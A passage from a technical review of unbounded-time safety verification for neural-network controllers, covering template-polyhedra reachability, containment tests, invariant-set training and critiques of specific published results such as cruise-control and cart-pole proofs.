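Cruise control has eight directions and two actions, so each piece requires up to 16 mixed-integer programs. The networks have two hidden layers of 64 neurons, so each program has 128 binary variables for the ReLUs. The bouncing-ball networks have layers of 32 neurons.

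### How the tool may have tested the union

Bacci and colleagues test each new set against the union of the earlier ones, but they do not describe the procedure. In his doctoral thesis, *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Bacci writes that the tool computes successors until every one is contained in "the set of previously visited abstract states". This could mean that each new polyhedron lies inside the union of all earlier ones, or inside a single earlier one. The second reading is more likely, because in a later chapter on a related method he compares each new polyhedron with individual earlier ones.

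Both versions are sound, but one takes much more computation than the other. If two polyhedra share a template, checking whether one contains the other takes almost no computation. The maximisation has already found exactly how far the inner polyhedron extends in each template direction, so it lies inside the outer one if none of its bounds exceeds the outer one's. For cruise control this takes eight comparisons. Checking 610 polyhedra against each other takes about three million comparisons.

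The union test is coNP-hard in general, but existing software can do it. *PPL Containment check in multiple polytopes*, a BUGSENG support page for the Parma Polyhedra Library, describes a function that returns true exactly when a polyhedron lies inside the union of a list of polyhedra. To reproduce the 2021 results, an analyst could run the comparisons first and call this function only for the pieces that remain.

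### Results for 39 agents

Bacci and colleagues trained all the networks by reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from rewards in simulation. Each verification run had a 300-second limit on a four-core machine. The last three columns are averages over the runs that produced a proof.

| Loop | Template | Proved | Steps to close | Polyhedra | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | box | 11 of 11 | 237 | 477 | 40 |
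| Bouncing ball | octagon | 11 of 11 | 203 | 411 | 47 |
| Cruise control, exact observations | custom | 20 of 22 | 467 | 610 | 171 |
| Cruise control, observation error up to 0.05 | custom | 5 of 22 | 226 | 337 | 124 |
| Cart-pole, step of 0.001 s | custom | 4 of 6 | 27 | 18 | 67 |
| Cart-pole, step of 0.02 s | custom | 3 of 6 | 100 | 125 | 174 |

A reach set can take many steps to fall inside an earlier one. The cruise-control runs needed 467 steps on average, or 47 seconds of driving, whereas the NNV study in the first section stopped after 50. But the sets rarely split, because only a change of action or plant mode creates a new piece. The finished cruise-control proofs average only 1.3 polyhedra per step.

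The average run time per polyhedron is far higher for the nonlinear plant, the cart-pole, at between 1.4 and 3.7 seconds, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the ball and 0.3 for cruise control.

In the bouncing-ball task, the agent can hit the ball downwards with a piston to keep it bouncing. The ball starts between 7 and 10 metres up and loses a tenth of its speed at every bounce. Bacci's thesis defines a single unsafe state, the ball at rest on the ground. Proving that the ball avoids this state also guarantees that it always keeps some minimum height or speed, because a finite collection of closed polyhedra that misses a point also misses a small region around it. The published results don't give the size of that minimum.

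These proofs cover models that move in discrete steps. The ball's model, for example, holds the velocity constant for 0.1 seconds at a time. A proof for the physical ball would also have to cover the error of this approximation and the states between steps.

The success rates are also not typical of trained networks in general, because most of these networks had already done well in long simulations. Before trying to verify a cruise controller trained with the simpler reward, Bacci and colleagues required it to survive full simulated episodes of 1,000 steps. Cart-pole training normally continued until the average score was within 50 points of the 8,000 maximum.

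The tool proves 20 cruise controllers safe without observation error, but only 5 when the observed distance and speed can each be off by up to 0.05. This shows that the tool could prove only a small fraction of the agents safe, not that only a small fraction remain safe, as Bacci and colleagues conclude. Near the boundary between braking and accelerating, an observation error makes both actions possible, so the tool has to follow both. The proof for a safe loop can then fail because the reach sets become too loose or time runs out. The five successful proofs took fewer steps on average than the 20 without error, probably because only the easiest cases were left.

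For comparison, Bacci and colleagues tried a simpler method that analyses the network without considering the loop. It computes ranges of observations for which the network may choose each action, then uses these ranges as switching rules for the plant. This method proved none of the agents safe. It loses the connection between state and control, much as the separate intervals do in the section on enclosure error.

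### Choosing the template

For cruise control, whether a reach set fell inside an earlier one depended on the template. Bacci and colleagues compared three templates on one separately trained network, which is meant to keep a car 10 metres behind the one in front, starting from 20 to 40 metres behind it.

With boxes, the computed distance reached zero, which counts as a crash. A box bounds each car's position separately, so it includes states that pair the front car's rearmost possible position with the follower's foremost possible position, even if no trajectory has both at once. Octagons avoided the false crash, but their reach sets never fell inside earlier ones because the cars' absolute positions kept growing.

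The run closed with the custom template, which bounds only the distance between the cars, the difference between their speeds, the front car's speed and the follower's acceleration, each from above and below. This template also needs less computation per step, because a full octagon in six variables has 72 directions and would require up to 144 mixed-integer programs per piece instead of 16.

The analyst must choose the template by hand. Bacci and colleagues list automatic refinement as future work, although one template per task was enough for many different networks. Their examples suggest that a template should bound every quantity in the safety condition, every variable in the nonlinear equations and every network input, but leave out any quantity that drifts. If a network input drifts, these aims conflict, and the analyst must first change variables.

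### Two set-ups that do not fit the results

In the cruise-control experiments, the front car starts at a position between 40 and 50 metres and the follower between 0 and 10, so the cars may be only 30 metres apart. The front car drives at 28 metres per second and the follower at 36, and the follower can brake at most at 1 metre per second squared. Even if the follower brakes fully from the start, it takes eight seconds to slow to the front car's speed, and the gap shrinks by about 32 metres in that time. No controller can therefore prevent a crash from the closest starting positions.

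Yet Bacci and colleagues report 20 proofs, and the thesis repeats the same starting values. Either the program used different numbers or it wrongly reported safety. A misprint could explain the discrepancy, since the crash would be avoidable at a starting speed of 35.6 metres per second. Anyone who wants to rely on these proofs should check the values in the code.

A short calculation like this should come before any proof attempt, to check whether some controller could keep the plant safe from every initial state. The states from which a controller can do this form the maximal controlled invariant set. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) computes inner and outer approximations of this set for plants whose model includes a neural network. If part of the initial set lies outside the outer approximation, no controller can keep the plant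 safe from there. If the whole initial set lies within the inner approximation, a safe controller exists, but a given trained network may still fail.

The cart-pole has a different problem. Its network reads the pole's angle and angular velocity and the cart's position and velocity, but the template is an octagon over only the pole's two values. Leaving out the cart is sound in itself, but the polyhedron then contains every cart position and velocity, and the next mixed-integer program has to search all of them.

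But such a search should almost always fail. Far enough from the centre, a ReLU network's outputs change linearly with position, so one output generally ends up larger than the other whatever the pole's angle. The program can therefore find positions at which the network keeps pushing the same way until the pole falls. Bacci and colleagues nevertheless report 4 and 3 proofs. Either these networks did not really depend on the cart's position and velocity, or something in the program limited both.

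One possible limit is the constant M in their encoding of the ReLUs, which replaces the bounds l and u from the first section. M must exceed every value that a neuron can take, and no finite M does if the network takes an unbounded position as input. The program then excludes distant positions without warning, and the proof holds only while the cart stays within an unstated range. Bacci and colleagues write that M does not restrict the state, and the thesis adds that a suitable value can be found by experiment, but neither point justifies a finite M for an unbounded input. A sound proof would add bounds on the cart's position and velocity to the template, or use a network that takes neither as input.

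### Containment when the controller acts at random

Each of these controllers always chooses the same action for the same observation. Bacci also studies controllers that choose actions randomly, with probabilities that the network computes. Every action then has some chance of occurring in every state, so he thinks an invariant set that avoids the unsafe states is unlikely to exist. Instead, he bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps.

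Checking containment still saves time, because when a new polyhedron lies inside an earlier one, the program merges the two and computes no further successors for the new one. In a 20-step bouncing-ball analysis with boxes, merging reduced the number of polyhedra from 18,890 to 1,727 and the time from 91 minutes to 30, but it raised the bound on the failure probability from 0.006 to 0.63. With octagons, merging reduced the time from 111 minutes to 33, and the bound was 0 with or without merging.

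The bound rises because merging gives the smaller polyhedron the worst-case probability of the larger one. Merging loses nothing in an invariance proof, since the larger set has to be entirely safe anyway.

### Networks with memory

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, apply the same stopping rule to recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from one step to the next. They write requirements in linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually"; safety for all time is an "always" requirement. They claim to be the first to verify unbounded requirements in standard reinforcement-learning environments, although Bacci and colleagues published their cart-pole proofs four years earlier.

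Two searches for an invariant set run at the same time. The first computes reach sets from the initial set, as usual, and tests whether a new one falls inside the union of earlier ones. These sets include the controller's hidden state, so a controller with 32 memory values adds 32 dimensions to the containment test.

The second starts from the set X of all states that the system can ever occupy. Let M_t be the set of states the system can reach in exactly t steps from X. From step t onwards, the state must lie in M_t, because the state t steps earlier was in X. If M_t and the first t reach sets are all safe, the loop is safe forever.

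Suppose the running example starts in [−0.2, 0.2] and safety requires |x| ≤ 0.4. With X = [−1, 1], the sets are M_1 = [−0.5, 0.5] and M_2 = [−0.3, 0.3]. The first two reach sets are [−0.2, 0.2] and [−0.18, 0.18], so the proof is complete. It requires neither a containment test between reach sets nor monotone enclosures.

In return, the analyst must know that no trajectory leaves X. Suppose X = [−1, 1], the loop is x⁺ = 1.5x, and safety requires |x| ≤ 1.2. The method would report success because all of X is safe, but a trajectory that starts at 0.5 exceeds 1.2 after three steps. In the running example, M_1 lies inside X, so no trajectory leaves X.

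Hosseini and colleagues do not explain how their program tests the union. They solved every cart-pole case with a mixed-integer encoding that describes each reach set exactly by including all the steps leading to it. Checking whether M_t is safe is then an ordinary mixed-integer program. The union test is harder because it requires checking, for every state in the new set, whether some trajectory reaches the same state at an earlier step, and a single mixed-integer program cannot express "for every state there is a trajectory".

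The exact encoding also grows with every step. In separate finite-horizon tests of the encoding on a simulated moon lander, checking the tightest limit on the lander's angle took 50 seconds at step 5 and 396 seconds at step 10. The cart-pole search covered at most nine steps, with a time limit of 10,000 seconds. Bacci and colleagues' tool went much further because it replaces the exact successor with template polyhedra at every step, so the programs for each piece stay the same size.

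For the cart-pole, Hosseini and colleagues report invariant sets for a network with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons at four different limits on the pole's angle. These runs took between 5 and 12 seconds. The proof for a network with one layer of 32 neurons took 41 seconds at the tightest limit. A third network, with one layer of 16 neurons, violated the requirement.

Some of these results conflict with the published algorithm. The reach sets do not depend on the angle limit, so a run that closes safely under the tightest limit must also close, at the same step, under every looser one. But for the 32-neuron network, the runs under two of the looser limits timed out and the run under the third took 7,571 seconds. Three of the other proofs rely on the second method after a single step. That would require every state in X, or at least every state one step later, to have the cart within 1 of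 the centre. X includes positions up to 4.8, and no realistic push moves a cart from there to within 1 of the centre in one short step.

The algorithm as printed also never checks whether the initial set meets the safety requirement. If the loop x⁺ = 0 starts at x = 5 and safety requires x ≤ 1, the algorithm reports that the loop is always safe. Anyone who implements it should add this check.

### An overlap is not a cycle

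Hosseini and colleagues also try to refute "eventually" requirements, such as "the pendulum eventually stands upright". A lasso is a trajectory that returns to an earlier state without having met the requirement, so it can repeat the same path forever.

Their algorithm reports a lasso whenever two reach sets overlap, provided it has removed all states that meet the requirement. This is unsound if the initial set contains more than one state. For the loop x⁺ = x + 1 started in [0, 1], the first two sets are [0, 1] and [1, 2], which share the point 1. One trajectory starts there and another arrives there a step later, but neither returns to an earlier state. The algorithm would report that some trajectory never reaches 10, although all of them do.

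Their exact encoding makes the repair simple. The program should require a single trajectory to be in the same state at two different steps, which adds one equation per state variable, including those of the hidden state. An overlap is equally uninformative for an "always" requirement, which still needs the containment test.

### Training a controller so that a set is invariant

If the analyst can still change the controller, they can choose a set first and train the network until that set is invariant. The reach set after one step then falls inside the chosen set, which completes the proof.

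*Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training* (2024) does this for polytopes and continuous feedback, and includes examples with more than 50 state variables. It introduces one new coordinate for every pair of opposite faces, so the polytope becomes part of a box. For the hexagon from the first section, these coordinates are y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₂ and y₃ = x₁ − x₂, each between −2 and 2. As with the boxes in the section on enclosure error, it is enough to check that the state moves inwards on every side.

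To evaluate the network, the program has to recover x from y, which it can do in several ways. In the hexagon, x₁ equals both y₁ and y₂ + y₃. On the side y₂ = 2, interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] for y₁ and [0, 4] for y₂ + y₃, while the true range is [0, 2]. Training therefore searches over these ways of recovering x while adjusting the network. A term in the loss function penalises outward motion, and the check takes little computation in each training iteration.

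*Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains a controller for a non-convex set. Containment in such a set is hard to test directly, so the method uses the set's complement. The successor set lies inside the chosen set if it stays within the overall state space and does not touch the complement. A mixed-integer program can test for overlap even though both sets are non-convex.

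The example is a double integrator, whose only states are position and velocity. Training succeeded after 625 iterations. Even for this simple plant, representing the complement took 84 continuous generators, 22 binary generators and 60 constraints. The chosen set was also favourable because it came from two convex regions for which an invariant controller was known to exist. For learned or general nonlinear plants, it is unclear how to find a set that any controller could make invariant.

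Training makes sense when the designers control both the network and the choice of set, but it does not help someone who has to judge a network already in use.

### Most verification still stops at a horizon

Much recent work on trained controllers proves safety only up to a fixed step. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) gradually extends the verified horizon during training and learns separate controllers for different initial states. On five control problems, it verifies safety over finite horizons, some up to ten times as long as those of earlier methods. In simulation, the trained controllers also stayed safe throughout full test episodes. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) also computes reach sets during training, but tests them against safety specifications chosen in advance, not against earlier reach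 sets.

The containment test takes too little computation to explain this. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) encloses each successor in a box, so testing whether one reach set lies inside another would take two comparisons per state variable. If the method encodes several steps together to get tighter boxes, only the initial set or a box from which the run continued can serve as the containing set.

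The benchmarks also encourage proofs over a finite time horizon. The cruise-control, TORA and unicycle comparisons described earlier run for only 20 to 50 steps, so a tool can do well on them even if its reach sets keep growing.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) includes an unbounded-time test for controllers that take images as input. The method divides the state space into a grid and stores each reach set as a list of cells. It runs until the list converges to an invariant set or the analysis reaches a step limit. To test whether a new reach set falls inside the union of earlier ones, it checks whether each of the new set's cells is already on the list. A bounded state space has a finite number of cells, so without the step limit the list would eventually stop growing.

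The proofs can take a lot of computation because of the number of cells. With 100 divisions per coordinate, two state variables give 10,000 cells, but six give a trillion. The cells also enlarge the computed reach set at every step, because the tool continues from whole cells even if the true set touches only their corners. The method can reduce this error by computing several steps at once, but it then also has to compute the steps in between, since the loop may be unsafe there.
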